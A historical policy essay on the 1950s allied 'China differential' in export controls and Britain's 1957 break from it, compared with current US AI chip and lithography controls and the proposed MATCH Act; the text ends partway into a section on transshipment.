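# CHINCOM and the end of the "China differential": what the 1950s embargo suggests about AI chip controls

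## What CHINCOM was and how the China differential worked

CHINCOM, the China Committee, was a body in Paris through which the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to the People's Republic of China. It began work in 1952, during the Korean War, as an offshoot of CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, which handled controls on exports to the Soviet Union and its European satellites. CHINCOM's lists were longer than CoCom's, so Western firms could sell certain goods to Moscow that they could not sell to Beijing. These goods made up what officials called the China differential. Britain abandoned the differential in May 1957, and most of the other allies followed.

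The episode matters today because American officials again want allies to withhold technology from China, this time AI chips and the machines that make them. Gray, in *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, argues that allies tolerated the strictest controls while the threat from China felt immediate and returned to their commercial interests when it receded. Judging whether that lesson applies to AI chips depends a good deal on understanding how the old system worked, and in particular on distinguishing its several levels of control, which are easy to confuse.

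### CoCom and the war in Korea

American controls on strategic trade with the Soviet bloc began with a National Security Council decision in December 1947. They were of limited use alone because Western Europe and Canada could supply many of the same goods. According to the Commerce Department's *The Consultative Group* (1955), a secret draft staff study, American officials first lobbied European governments one at a time. In early 1949 Britain and France drew up a joint list, based on the American lists but much shorter. That autumn several governments met informally in Paris and formed the Consultative Group, in which ministers or heads of delegation settled general policy. In January 1950 the group agreed to create CoCom as its permanent working committee, which first met the following month.

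By 1955 fifteen countries took part: Belgium, Canada, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy, Japan, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. No treaty bound them. *Japan's Postwar Economy* calls the arrangement an informal international organization, and the Commerce study describes its controls as voluntary. Any member could apply stricter controls than the common lists required. If a member wanted looser ones, the others could try to persuade it not to, and the United States could also use its aid as leverage.

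China entered the Korean War in late 1950, and in December the United States responded by freezing Chinese assets and stopping all trade with the mainland. According to the CIA's *U.S. Mechanisms for the Control of Exports and of Transshipments* (1952), every shipment to China now needed a licence, and the policy was to refuse all applications.

The United Nations took a more limited step. On 18 May 1951 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 500 (V) by 47 votes to none, with eight abstentions. It recommended that all states embargo arms, the means of producing them, atomic energy materials, petroleum and transport materials of strategic value to China and North Korea. This gave the allies a common but narrow public basis for restricting trade with China. According to the Commerce Department study, governments that honoured the resolution "do not feel impelled to maintain a complete embargo".

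### When the differential began

Accounts differ on when the differential began. Gray writes that CoCom's members raised their controls on China above the Soviet level in January 1952, while other histories date the differential from the creation of CHINCOM that September. Two American documents narrow the range of possible dates.

The earlier one is a set of briefing comments of 15 January 1952, filed as the CIA's *National Security Council Progress Report on NSC 104/2 Dated 26 December 1952* (1952). The date in that title is wrong, because the progress report is from December 1951. The comments cite a telegram from Paris of 3 January and describe CoCom's discussions of the China embargo as "still inconclusive". The later one appears in the editors' notes to Bruce's *The Acting Secretary of State to the Embassy in Portugal* (1952). On 20 May 1952 the State Department instructed its embassy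 in Lisbon to propose that Portugal apply "the COCOM China embargo list" to Macao. A separate list for China would have had little point if it matched the Soviet one.

So the allied differential took shape between early January and 20 May 1952. Gray's date of January is possible only if CoCom settled the matter in the weeks after that inconclusive telegram, and a September date is too late. CHINCOM took over an existing, stricter China list.

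### The compromise over a China Committee

The allies argued that summer about who should run the list. The argument centred on Japan, which had just regained its sovereignty and was not yet in CoCom. American officials wanted a Far East Consultative Group with its own Far East CoCom, parallel to the European bodies. In *Japanese Export Controls*, McClurkin (1952) reported from the State Department in July that Britain insisted that Japan join the existing structure and said that France and Canada agreed. The five governments were due to meet in Washington on 28 July.

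The governments compromised. Japan joined the Consultative Group and CoCom, and the China Committee was set up within the same organization. Its permanent members were Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States, but any country in the group could take part in its discussions and decisions. The Commerce Department study dates the formal instruction to set up the committee to 19 November 1952 and its first meeting to 29 November, while *Japan's Postwar Economy* says it was created in September, when Japan joined. The governments probably agreed on the committee in September and it started work in November, but the two accounts do not fully agree.

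### Japan's secret promise

In return for its seat, Japan accepted strict export controls under a secret agreement that American and Japanese negotiators initialled on 5 September 1952. Acheson (1952) set out the terms for American embassies in *The Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices*. Japan would embargo everything on any international control list, everything on the American security lists that the allies had not adopted, and further goods that the two governments would agree on. Among the other CoCom members, only the United States and Canada had stricter controls.

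The U.S. Defense Department had wanted Japan to keep every control it had applied before independence. According to the State Department's *Notes of the Secretary of State's Staff Meeting*, officials there thought this was hopeless and expected Japan to appeal to the British and French if pushed. One official also predicted that once Japan joined CoCom, it would see how much less the Europeans had accepted.

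American officials submitted about 400 items for the further set of goods. McClurkin (1953) recorded in *Japan's Export Security Controls* that Japan accepted some 280 without question, which left 120 to negotiate. The American agencies could not agree on a position on 40 of those because Commerce Department technicians were busy with other things. Both governments kept the agreement secret, and McClurkin thought it increasingly hard for Tokyo to maintain "the fiction" that it was not consulting the Americans.

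By August 1953 Japan was asking for release from its extra controls, which Johnson (1953), in *Japan's Trade with Communist China*, put at more than 400 items beyond the allied list. In March 1954 the National Security Council (1954) decided to let Japan reduce its controls gradually to the CHINCOM level. According to the State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Japan* (1954), Japan had counted 383 excess items, and American officials proposed that it remove controls on no more than 30 a week, with only routine announcements, so that Beijing would not think the embargo was collapsing.

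### What the lists barred

CoCom graded goods for the Soviet bloc by how dangerous a sale would be. Members refused to sell items on International List I, the embargo list. They sold items on List II within quotas. They sold items on List III freely but monitored the quantities. Munitions and atomic energy had their own embargo lists.

The China embargo covered all three lists. The NSC Planning Board's *United States and Free World Controls Over Transactions with Communist China*, written in March 1954, defines the CHINCOM level as Lists I, II and III together, plus a China Special List of additional machine tools, iron and steel products and power equipment. A British firm could therefore sell some items to the Soviet Union under quota, or simply by recording the sale, that were embargoed for China.

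The CIA's *Index to International China Embargo List* includes power-driven can-making machinery, which came from the old watch list. It also includes metalworking machine tools of any kind not specified elsewhere, along with cutting tools, hand-held power drills and similar equipment. Machines designed to make civilian hardware, such as needles, pins, buttons and nails, were exempt. An item listed without a technical specification covered all varieties, and second-hand goods were treated the same as new ones. Some civilian-looking entries were not part of the differential. Equipment for producing antibiotics, for example, was also on the Soviet embargo list.

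A government could use the exceptions procedure to ship an embargoed item in a particular case. According to the index, the formal procedure, set out in CoCom paper 471, covered goods that had come from the embargo and quantitative lists, but not those that came only from the watch list or the China Special List. Exceptions involved conditions like those proposed for Macao, whose authorities would certify that listed imports were essential for local use and report them all to CoCom. Portugal rejected that proposal, according to the notes to the Bruce telegram. In 1954, Japan was preparing to ask CHINCOM for an exception for "GI sheets" (presumably galvanised iron) and automotive parts. Members used exceptions far more heavily in the years that followed.

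The United States backed the lists with the Battle Act of 1951, which made American aid conditional on the recipient's embargo of strategic goods. *Japan's Postwar Economy* holds that this leverage "doubtless had an impact" on whether countries kept to CoCom's decisions. But the leverage depended on continued aid, and the Commerce Department study noted in 1955 that American aid was falling while European factories had surpluses to sell. Politics also limited its use, since the NSC Planning Board wanted allies to match American policy on China, but without pressure that would be "seriously divisive".

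### Why China was treated more harshly

The official reason for treating China differently from the rest of the bloc was that "Communist China is a military aggressor". The phrase comes from NSC 152/2, the economic defence policy that President Eisenhower approved on 31 July 1953, and is printed in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the paper.

The Korean armistice was four days old, and a penalty for aggression is hard to defend to allies after the fighting stops. The same paper therefore directed American officials to work harder to keep the allies from relaxing their controls.

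By March 1954 the NSC Planning Board was proposing a broader aim, to slow China's industrialisation and damage its relations with Moscow. The CIA's *Controls on Trade with Communist China* gave some support to the first part, judging that China could not become an industrial and military power without extensive imports of capital goods. This rationale was more durable than punishment because it still applied after a ceasefire. But the allies had never agreed to it. According to the Commerce Department study, most of them accepted controls on goods of direct military importance but did not generally accept them on goods that merely supported industry.

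### Two gaps

The word "embargo" covers both CHINCOM's controls and a stricter American ban. CHINCOM's lists restricted more goods than CoCom's, and all the members had agreed to apply this extra restriction, known as the China differential. The United States alone went further and imposed a total ban. Its allies could therefore sell China unlisted goods that American firms could not.

The gap between American and CHINCOM controls could change independently of the China differential. In March 1954 the Commerce Department proposed lowering American controls to the CHINCOM level, which would have closed that gap and left the differential unchanged. The department called the extra American restrictions an "unnecessary discrimination against American business". State, Defense and the foreign aid agency disagreed. According to the NSC Planning Board's account of their case, the direct economic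 effect was not a compelling reason either way, but the American ban mattered because it helped keep the allies from relaxing their own controls. The National Security Council postponed a decision.

The first gap changed next. Britain had been pressing since March 1954 for deep cuts in CoCom's lists, and a revision took effect on 26 August. The table below gives the Commerce Department study's round figures for the three international lists. Its last row is a count of the China Special List entries in the CIA index.

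| List | Soviet bloc before August 1954 | Soviet bloc after | China, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, embargo | about 260 items | about 170 | old list under embargo |
| II, quantitative | about 90 | about 20 | old list under embargo |
| III, watch | about 100 | about 60 | old list under embargo |
| China Special List | not listed | not listed | about 40 entries under embargo |

The revision left the controls on China unchanged, but the differential grew from roughly 230 items (the quantitative, watch and special lists) to about 320. The increase was larger for goods that the Soviet bloc could buy without any control but China could not buy at all, from about 40 to about 240. These figures are rough because the lists overlap, an entry may cover one instrument or a whole class of machinery, and the published totals are net of additions. The figure of 320 is therefore better read as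 an upper limit than as an exact count.

The revised Soviet lists did not include can-making machinery or equipment for high-vacuum freeze-drying, though the freeze-drying equipment had been on the Soviet embargo list until then. Equipment for making chlorine moved from the embargo list to the watch list. China could not buy any of these goods without an exception. A separate CIA review put about a hundred of the differential's items in the class of least strategic or economic importance to China.

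### Through Poland to China

Goods covered by the differential could still reach China through the Soviet bloc. For example, a West European mill could not sell a steel product on the China Special List to a Chinese buyer, but it could sell it to a Polish one, because no CoCom list covered the product. The steel could then go on to China from a Polish port. The allies' controls barred Western ships from delivering such goods, but a ship from the bloc could carry them. China paid more for freight, paid a premium to whoever arranged the deal, and waited longer.

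A CIA study found that more than 100,000 tons of controlled Western goods reached China through the ports of the European bloc in 1954, including over a quarter of China's iron and steel imports that year.

The allies had designed their safeguards against diversion for the Soviet lists. Importing governments certified that sensitive goods had arrived and come under their control, and exporting governments issued certificates for goods in transit. According to the Commerce Department study, the first check covered munitions, atomic energy, embargo and quantitative items, and the second covered only the first three. Neither covered the special China items. Members had agreed to try to keep exports to Eastern Europe from undermining the China controls, but the study found no concerted effort to do so.

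The detour also divided the allies. West European exporters could sell goods to Eastern Europe, from where they could be shipped on to China. Japan, which was close to China but far from Eastern Europe, could not do the same, and it complained that the 1954 revision had given the Europeans an advantage. In August 1955, according to State Department records, a French Foreign Ministry official told the American embassy that the disparity between the two sets of controls was ineffective and that his government wanted the China controls reduced to the CoCom level.

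## How the differential ended: the diplomatic record

The differential outlasted the Korean armistice of July 1953 by almost four years. From 1955, Britain, France and Japan pressed for change while American officials tried to keep the subject off the agenda in Paris. After two years of this pressure, Washington should not have been surprised when Britain dropped the differential on its own in May 1957.

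### The meeting that kept being postponed

The pressure grew after July 1955, when the American, Soviet, British and French leaders met in Geneva and relations between East and West seemed to improve. In early August France called for a meeting of the Consultative Group, as any member could, to close the gap between the two sets of controls. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Director for Operations, International Cooperation Administration (DeLany)*, DeLany warned the head of the American aid agency that without allied support the United States would find it almost impossible to avoid relaxing the controls. He wanted ambassadors to lobby Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Japan not to change the controls until after a foreign ministers' conference in October.

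France had proposed to meet on 27 September, but on 26 September American and British officials in London provisionally agreed that the group should not meet until December. In November John Foster Dulles, the Secretary of State, asked for more time. He hoped to use the controls as a bargaining counter in the talks that American and Chinese ambassadors had been holding in Geneva since August. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Foreign Ministers Meetings*, Harold Macmillan, then British foreign secretary, promised to try if Dulles had "a limited and definite purpose", though Britain's Board of Trade would object. The ambassadors quickly agreed to repatriate each other's citizens but achieved nothing else, according to Huang's *American Business and the China Trade Embargo in the 1950s*.

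The British tried again in January 1956, before Prime Minister Anthony Eden visited Washington. The N.Z. Press Association's *Ban on China Trade* reported that American officials were unlikely even to consider a revision before a general political settlement with Beijing. But the officials had a small offer ready: to drop 19 items from the China list. President Eisenhower told Eden that he thought 19 items were too few to negotiate with, and the two leaders announced a review of the controls "in the light of changing conditions".

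The review produced nothing that year. Within weeks a Senate committee under John McClellan opened hearings on trade with communist countries, and several senators threatened to vote against the foreign aid bill. The administration put off a decision until after the November election. In April 1957 Swingler, a Labour MP, complained in Parliament that the Paris group had met 47 times since a British minister had raised hopes a year earlier that the controls would be relaxed (Hansard 1957).

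### What each side argued

The CIA's *British Considerations of the Reduction of East-West Trade Controls* (1955) records both sides' arguments at the London talks of September 1955 in unusual detail. The British wanted a single, shorter list for the whole communist world. The existing lists were designed for a long war of attrition, in which an enemy's industrial base would matter a great deal. British planners now expected thermonuclear weapons to destroy most industry at the start of a war, so they saw less point in denying the other side machinery.

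The British thought the differential was even harder to defend. It covered goods that had been useful to China in the Korean fighting, which was over. China could get the same goods through Eastern Europe, and the British saw little strategic value in making it pay more for them. Ministers could no longer persuade Parliament that the gap had any logic. The British also thought the controls were breaking down, and that the allies would do better to relax them in an orderly way than to let constant questions and wholesale exceptions discredit them.

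Robert Barnett of the State Department answered for the Americans. He conceded that the controls had limited economic and military effects, but argued that they put pressure on China because it resented being treated as a pariah by a large group of countries. He added that the United Nations had never withdrawn its embargo resolution, that China was building up its air power opposite Taiwan, and that the United States carried most of the military burden in the Pacific and so deserved special deference on what security there required. Dulles agreed about the psychological effect and, according to Huang, called China's sense of ostracism "the greatest pressure we can bring to bear".

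Neither the British nor the American government believed that the differential kept the goods out of China. The British concluded that it was pointless, and the Americans that its value was mainly symbolic. But it could only symbolize allied unity while the allies were willing to defend it in public, and the British had just said that they couldn't.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that relaxing the controls would probably lead to communist domination of the island chain off the Asian coast, which included Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines. Walter Robertson, the State Department's senior official for the Far East, responded to the point about re-exports. He said that even when the American embargo failed to stop goods from reaching China through the Soviet Union, the detour put a heavy strain on communist transport. He was right, but this was a modest benefit to set against a growing quarrel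 with the allies.

### Hong Kong, sterling and diesel engines

By 1957 the British debate was largely about trade. On 18 April John Rankin, a Labour MP from Glasgow, told the Commons that a local firm's diesel engines could go to China in tractors, under the exceptions procedure, but not in fishing boats, although both helped to produce food. Hansard records no explanation from the government.

After 1951 Hong Kong went on buying Chinese food and other goods but could sell China far less in return, so China accumulated sterling. Rankin's larger argument was that China could spend this surplus, which he put at around £100 million a year, on Japanese machinery, at the expense of British jobs. If he was right, the embargo was helping Britain's competitors. He also quoted the governor of Hong Kong, who had said that the controls did enormous damage to the colony without slowing China's industrialisation.

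One Conservative, William Teeling, disagreed. He said China took only about 0.6 per cent of British trade outside the Dominions, and asked why Britain should offend anti-communist opinion in Southeast Asia for so little. Macmillan came close to conceding the economic point in private, but few MPs in either party shared Teeling's conclusion. Douglas Jay, who spoke for Labour on trade, said his party's position was exactly that of the Federation of British Industries, the main employers' body. He accepted that there had been a case for the embargo in 1951 but thought it had been indefensible since the armistice.

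### Japan's need for markets

Japan had a stronger economic argument. China had been one of its main trading partners before the war. Japan now bought raw materials from the Americas at greater cost and ran a trade deficit that Dulles put at about a billion dollars. American military spending during the Korean War had covered much of the deficit, but only temporarily. Dulles wanted Japan to sell more to the United States and Southeast Asia instead. But American manufacturers objected to more Japanese imports, and memories of the Japanese occupation hindered trade with Southeast Asia.

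In June 1954, according to State Department records, Eisenhower complained about groups in Congress that variously opposed trade with China, more liberal trade in general, and even trade with Japan. Without some movement on these questions, he said, "we would lose Japan". Two years later he told the National Security Council that Japan must either trade with China or "pass a tin cup around in San Francisco".

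Charles Wilson, the defence secretary, suggested at that 1956 meeting that the Japanese should be free to try trading with China, so that they would discover for themselves that it was not the answer to all their problems and stop feeling that the United States had them "under wraps". His advice did not depend on the size of the China market, because an ally that is forbidden to trade can blame the ban for its difficulties even when the lost trade is small.

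### Erosion through exceptions

The formal lists remained in place during these arguments, but members made increasing use of their right to ask for exceptions. Kalijarvi (1957), in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs (Kalijarvi)*, gave the value of the embargoed goods that members had proposed to ship to China:

| Year | Exceptions presented |
|---|---|
| 1954 | $3 million |
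| 1955 | $10 million |
| 1956 | more than $79 million |

These figures cover cases presented and may be higher than the value of the goods that arrived. Still, the total rose more than 25-fold in two years. Kalijarvi wrote that the United States had blocked every attempt to revise the controls, but that the exceptions had "seriously weakened" them.

Joseph Dodge chaired the Council on Foreign Economic Policy, the White House body that coordinated policy on the controls. According to State Department records, he warned the National Security Council on 26 April 1956, before the full-year figure was available, that the long list of exceptions pointed to "the impending disintegration" of the controls, particularly those on China. The British had said the same in London seven months earlier. Dodge's warning suggests that the American refusal to revise the lists was partly self-defeating, because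 governments that could not get an item removed could ask to ship it anyway.

### Divided counsel in Washington

Eisenhower and most of his advisers wanted to separate China from the Soviet Union, but they disagreed about how. Eisenhower thought trade would give Beijing an alternative to Moscow. The advisers thought maximum pressure would strain the alliance by forcing China to ask the Soviet Union for more help than it could comfortably give. Huang notes that Eisenhower did not push his own view.

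After the Soviet invasion of Hungary in late 1956, officials proposed to tighten the controls. Eisenhower objected that they should be liberalised, but in January 1957 American negotiators still urged the allies to accept tighter controls overall. Most of the allies wanted looser ones. Kalijarvi warned in March that the issue threatened to divide the United States from Britain and France, and to a lesser extent from Japan. He recommended a new policy of allowing the China controls to be loosened somewhat in return for somewhat tighter controls on the Soviet bloc.

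This was a real concession, but it was late and conditional. The British, who had wanted a shorter list for everyone, would have to accept stricter controls on their Soviet trade in exchange for part of what they had asked for on China.

### The deadlock of May 1957

Macmillan became prime minister in January. At a conference with Eisenhower in Bermuda in March, the British said plainly that two sets of controls made no sense. On 18 April Ian Harvey, a junior Foreign Office minister, told the Commons that Britain hoped for agreement with Washington but must "reserve our own right to act", according to Hansard.

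The American proposals had arrived by the end of April. On 30 April, an MP asked Macmillan about press reports that the United States would relax the China list only if the allies lengthened the Soviet one (Hansard, *Trade with China*). Macmillan refused to comment because the talks were confidential, but the reports matched the bargain in Kalijarvi's memorandum.

The China Committee took up the proposals in the week of 6 May. On 15 May Selwyn Lloyd, the foreign secretary, told Dulles that Britain needed more freedom quickly because of the situation in Parliament. Dulles wanted Eisenhower to ask Macmillan for further concessions. Eisenhower remarked that China and the Soviet Union should basically be treated alike in this matter, but he sent the message on 16 May.

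The committee met the next day and failed to agree. When Allan Noble, a Foreign Office minister, reported this to the Commons on 20 May, MPs on both sides of the House complained. One Conservative called the difference between the Chinese and Soviet controls "illogical and irritating", and Noble replied that this was why the government wanted to resolve the matter. The United States was certainly isolated, although, according to Hansard, Noble would not say whether it was the only member opposed to liberalisation.

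Macmillan replied to Eisenhower on 21 May that the China business had become "almost as much an obsession with us" as with Congress. He accepted that China might only switch its purchases from one item to another, so that total trade hardly grew. But "traders never think like that", because each firm believes it can increase its own sales. Eisenhower replied that as an individual he agreed there was little profit in the differential for anyone, though their governments might have to "differ sharply" in their official positions.

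This exchange makes it hard to explain the break by the size of the China market, because Macmillan did not expect much from that market. But Parliament saw no reason for the restriction, many firms each imagined they had lost an order, and the American president had just told Macmillan, more or less, that he was right.

The committee met again on 27 May. According to Hansard, Lloyd told the Commons that day that the differential "should not continue" and that, after so much discussion, "a decision must be reached".

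### What Britain did on 30 May

Lloyd announced the decision three days later. Britain would "adopt the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc". Goods embargoed for both would remain under embargo. Other goods on the China list would move to the quantitative or watch list, or become free of control, depending on how Britain treated them in trade with the Soviet Union.

Firms could immediately get licences on request to sell to China goods that needed no licence for the Soviet bloc. Firms that wanted to sell goods under quota had to wait until the allies had discussed quotas for China in Paris. Lloyd said that Britain would continue to cooperate with its allies in controlling trade with both the Soviet bloc and China.

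Britain therefore withdrew from only one part of the allied policy. It stayed in CoCom and CHINCOM and kept some restrictions on trade with China. Sydney Silverman, a Labour MP who had campaigned for the change, congratulated Lloyd on a "belated if partial return to common sense", according to Hansard. Kenneth Younger, also of Labour, complained that three years of fruitless talks made consultation meaningless.

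### Why the United States did not punish its allies

The Defense Department proposed limited sanctions against Britain, and American law offered several means of imposing them, including the Battle Act's power to cut off aid. Huang argues that the administration had little choice but to accept the British decision unless it was willing to risk seriously disrupting relations.

It would also have been awkward to penalise a close ally for selling China only what the allies, with American agreement, already sold to the Soviet Union. Most of the other members wanted the same change, so punishing Britain alone would have been arbitrary, and punishing all of them would have endangered the controls on the Soviet Union, which mattered more. Britain was not a habitual offender either. The CIA's *CFEP Drafting Group Economic Defense Policy Review* describes it as "a positive force" in building the system.

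At a news conference on 5 June, President Eisenhower said that he belonged to the school that believes trade "cannot be stopped" in the long run, and that he saw less advantage in the differential than some people did. In *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*, written that month, Macmillan thanked him for having "done a lot to keep things quiet" in Congress and the press. Macmillan complained at greater length in the same letter about new American quotas on woollen cloth.

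The National Security Council formally adopted a revised policy on 12 September. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 336th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that the United States would not sanction allies for having ended the special China controls, but the policy did not rule out sanctions for future actions. It also called for bilateral talks to persuade individual allies to keep some part of the differential. Clarence Randall, who had succeeded Dodge as chairman of the Council on Foreign Economic Policy, presented the paper and thought the results of such talks were "largely a pious hope".

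Randall also doubted the American embargo itself, saying that it penalised American firms and gave the China trade to the Soviet Union. Wilson said that his own view was close to Randall's, but that his military colleagues were still too conscious of the Korean War to accept any trade with China. Dulles said he would agree with Randall if only the United States and the Soviet Union were involved, but he feared that any American relaxation would discourage the weaker non-communist states of Asia. Vice President Nixon sided with Dulles, and the embargo stayed.

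### The other allies, and the long aftermath

When Lloyd made his statement on 30 May, the other allies had not announced their positions. He thought they had been waiting for Britain and expected most of them to follow. Huang writes that West Germany and Japan were ready to do so. According to the State Department record, Randall told the National Security Council on 12 September that the multilateral China controls "had disappeared". Most of the change therefore happened within fifteen weeks, although these accounts do not show the order in which governments acted after Britain. In 1958 the Consultative Group, with American agreement, shortened its lists again and merged the Chinese and Soviet ones.

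The American embargo continued to cause friction because it also bound the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. In early 1958 Chinese buyers asked Ford's Canadian subsidiary about buying 1,000 vehicles. The company refused, at a time when Canadian car workers were losing their jobs. The Canadian government protested that American law was governing business in Canada, and in July Eisenhower agreed to allow exceptions for such subsidiaries.

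The United States kept its total embargo until 1971. A much smaller China differential, covering 42 items, appeared in 1968 or 1969, depending on the account. CHINCOM's members formally abolished it only in January 1972, more than fourteen years after the end of the policy it had been set up to run.

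## Whether allies could defect from AI chip controls in the same way

Britain could end the differential on its own because British factories made the goods it wanted to sell. No country is in that position with advanced chips. American firms such as Nvidia design most of the chips that train and run AI systems. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make much of the memory they need. These manufacturers depend on machines from suppliers such as Tokyo Electron in Japan and ASML in the Netherlands.

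American firms also supply some of the chipmaking machines and much of the design software. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) quote the analyst Emily Kilcrease as saying that virtually no chip can be produced without some American tools or software. So although Washington needs its allies' cooperation more than it did in 1957, it also has more power over their factories.

### How the allies were brought in

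In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It acted before its partners did, and in the meantime Chinese firms stockpiled chips, lithography machines (which print circuits on silicon) and chemicals. The Dutch government criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own controls on ASML's advanced machines that year. It has tightened them several times since, according to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026). A former Biden administration official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Dutch had agreed only "under significant duress", and spoke of "hammers in the background".

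The United States' main means of pressure is the foreign direct product rule, which extends its export controls to foreign-made goods produced with US technology. In October 2023 it claimed control over advanced lithography equipment with any American content. In December 2024 it widened the rule to cover more chips and machines. According to the Rhodium Group, a single American chip in a major component of a foreign plant could now bring that plant's products under US control.

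American officials negotiate AI chip controls with one government at a time, rather than through a committee like CHINCOM in Paris, and the results vary. South Korean firms have cut their exports of advanced chips to comply with American rules, but Seoul has passed no export controls of its own. Japan has controls but has avoided mentioning China in them.

Washington has also loosened its own rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted exports of American chip-design software and of Nvidia's H20, an AI chip the company had designed for China to fit within the earlier limits. By August it was allowing both again, reportedly in exchange for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

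### What the MATCH Act would do

Congress is considering whether to give the allies a deadline. Senators Pete Ricketts, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* in April 2026. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, is a co-sponsor, and the House has a companion bill.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban exports of deep ultraviolet lithography machines to all of China and restrict five Chinese chip firms by statute. These machines are a generation older than ASML's best, which use extreme ultraviolet light and which China already cannot buy. The bill also covers servicing.

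The bill would give allied governments 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their firms under the foreign direct product rule. FDD Action's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026), an advocacy group's endorsement of the bill, says this would cover all allied chipmaking tools built with American technology.

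### The sponsors' case

According to *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (2026), from the Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, adversaries should not be able to buy from the United States or its partners any "chokepoint" equipment they cannot build themselves. In a statement that Manufacturing Dive quotes, Kim, another sponsor, said that controlling advanced chips remained critical, but that China must also not gain the means to produce them.

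There is good evidence for this concern. Lind and Mastanduno report that when SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could not get extreme ultraviolet machines, it imported more deep ultraviolet ones and used them to make AI chips for Huawei. The yields were poor, but the machines that the existing controls still allowed China to buy were good enough to make the chips.

The sponsors also want the same rules for American and foreign toolmakers, so that a sale forbidden to an American firm does not go to a Dutch or Japanese one instead. FDD Action calls the difference in rules the "allied gap". The Commerce Department made a similar complaint in 1954, but its remedy was to lower American controls to the allied level, whereas the MATCH Act would raise allied controls to the American level.

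A deadline would also limit the delay between American and allied controls that has let Chinese firms stockpile. But firms could still stockpile a good deal in 150 days unless governments restrict sales in the meantime.

### The Dutch objections and the European response

By late June, Dutch ministers had already made two lobbying trips to Washington in a short period (NL Times, *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions*, 2026). Their public statements became tougher in November, as Congress negotiated over attaching the bill to the annual defence policy bill. By then the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026).

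The Dutch object mainly to the United States making the decision for them. On 25 November Tom Berendsen, the foreign minister, said in Beijing that the Netherlands did not want "unilateral decisions that have extraterritorial effect" (The News International, *Dutch minister comes forward about plans for US MATCH bill*, 2026). The next day Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and warned that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026).

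Sjoerdsma also argued that the bill would hurt chip industries elsewhere in Europe, and that Europe could not compete in AI if it fell behind in semiconductors. He said that if the bill passed, the Dutch would ask the American administration "to not enforce it".

Dutch Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the MATCH Act "extremely unwise" in Paris on 2 December. He said existing agreements were enough to deal with concerns about advanced technology, and his government maintains that Dutch export controls are among the strictest in Europe. The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). Lind and Mastanduno show how this could happen with the example of American controls on satellites containing American parts.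 Foreign firms designed the parts out, and the American share of the world market fell from 63 to 41 per cent between 1998 and 2005.

Other Europeans have taken the Dutch side. Maros Sefcovic, the EU trade commissioner, said on 30 November that allies should agree on controls together rather than impose them unilaterally, according to Xinhua's *Le PM néerlandais critique le projet américain de nouvelles restrictions* (2026). *US bid to extend China tech curbs 'comes at allies' expense* (Chen, 2026) reports that President Emmanuel Macron, standing beside Jetten, said Europe must show solidarity when a member state comes under economic pressure. The European Commission was weighing retaliation, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026).

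As of 5 December the bill had not become law. Dagblad010's *Jetten haalt bij Macron uit naar VS-plan exportbeperking ASML* (2026) expected a vote in the middle of the month and saw almost no chance of defeat while the bill was tied to defence spending. Jetten planned to raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami. The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported that he would also appeal directly to Congress. If the 150 days ran from enactment in December, they would end in May 2027.

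### A threat that fades

By May 1957 the Korean War had been over for almost four years. Gray cites a 1956 American intelligence estimate that found "a growing belief among the allies" that tensions might relax. Japan and the European allies, which had the machinery to sell, opposed the differential. South Korea, Taiwan, South Vietnam and the Philippines supported it but did not belong to CHINCOM.

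Today South Korea and Taiwan are among the most important suppliers. They are still the most exposed to a war, but Lind and Mastanduno think this now makes them wary of antagonising China. Japan has moved closer to Washington. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct threat from China, and NATO worries about China largely because it supports Russia.

The chip controls do not depend on a single war, so no armistice can suddenly remove the reason for them. That makes a collapse like the one in 1957 less likely. But the allies have never fully shared the American view of the threat. If Europeans worry about China mostly because they worry about Russia, a settlement in Ukraine could weaken their concern even if China's conduct did not change.

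### Who loses the sales

The differential cost American firms nothing extra, since Washington had already banned all their trade with China. British and Japanese firms lost business, although Macmillan expected little from the Chinese market.

Much more money is at stake now. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, according to Lind and Mastanduno, whereas the Warsaw Pact never accounted for more than a tenth of the CoCom countries' trade. China can also retaliate by withholding critical minerals. Gray writes, "Every country has its Hong Kong", comparing these interests with Britain's in its colony.

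But American toolmakers also want to sell to China, which no American firm could legally do in 1957. Both sides can therefore complain of unequal losses, and the sponsors do. The allied losses are concentrated in a few companies, which gives the Dutch government a strong reason to defend ASML but also means Washington has few exporters to watch.

### Supply by another route

In the 1950s the detour through Poland let the British argue that the differential made goods dearer for China without keeping them out.

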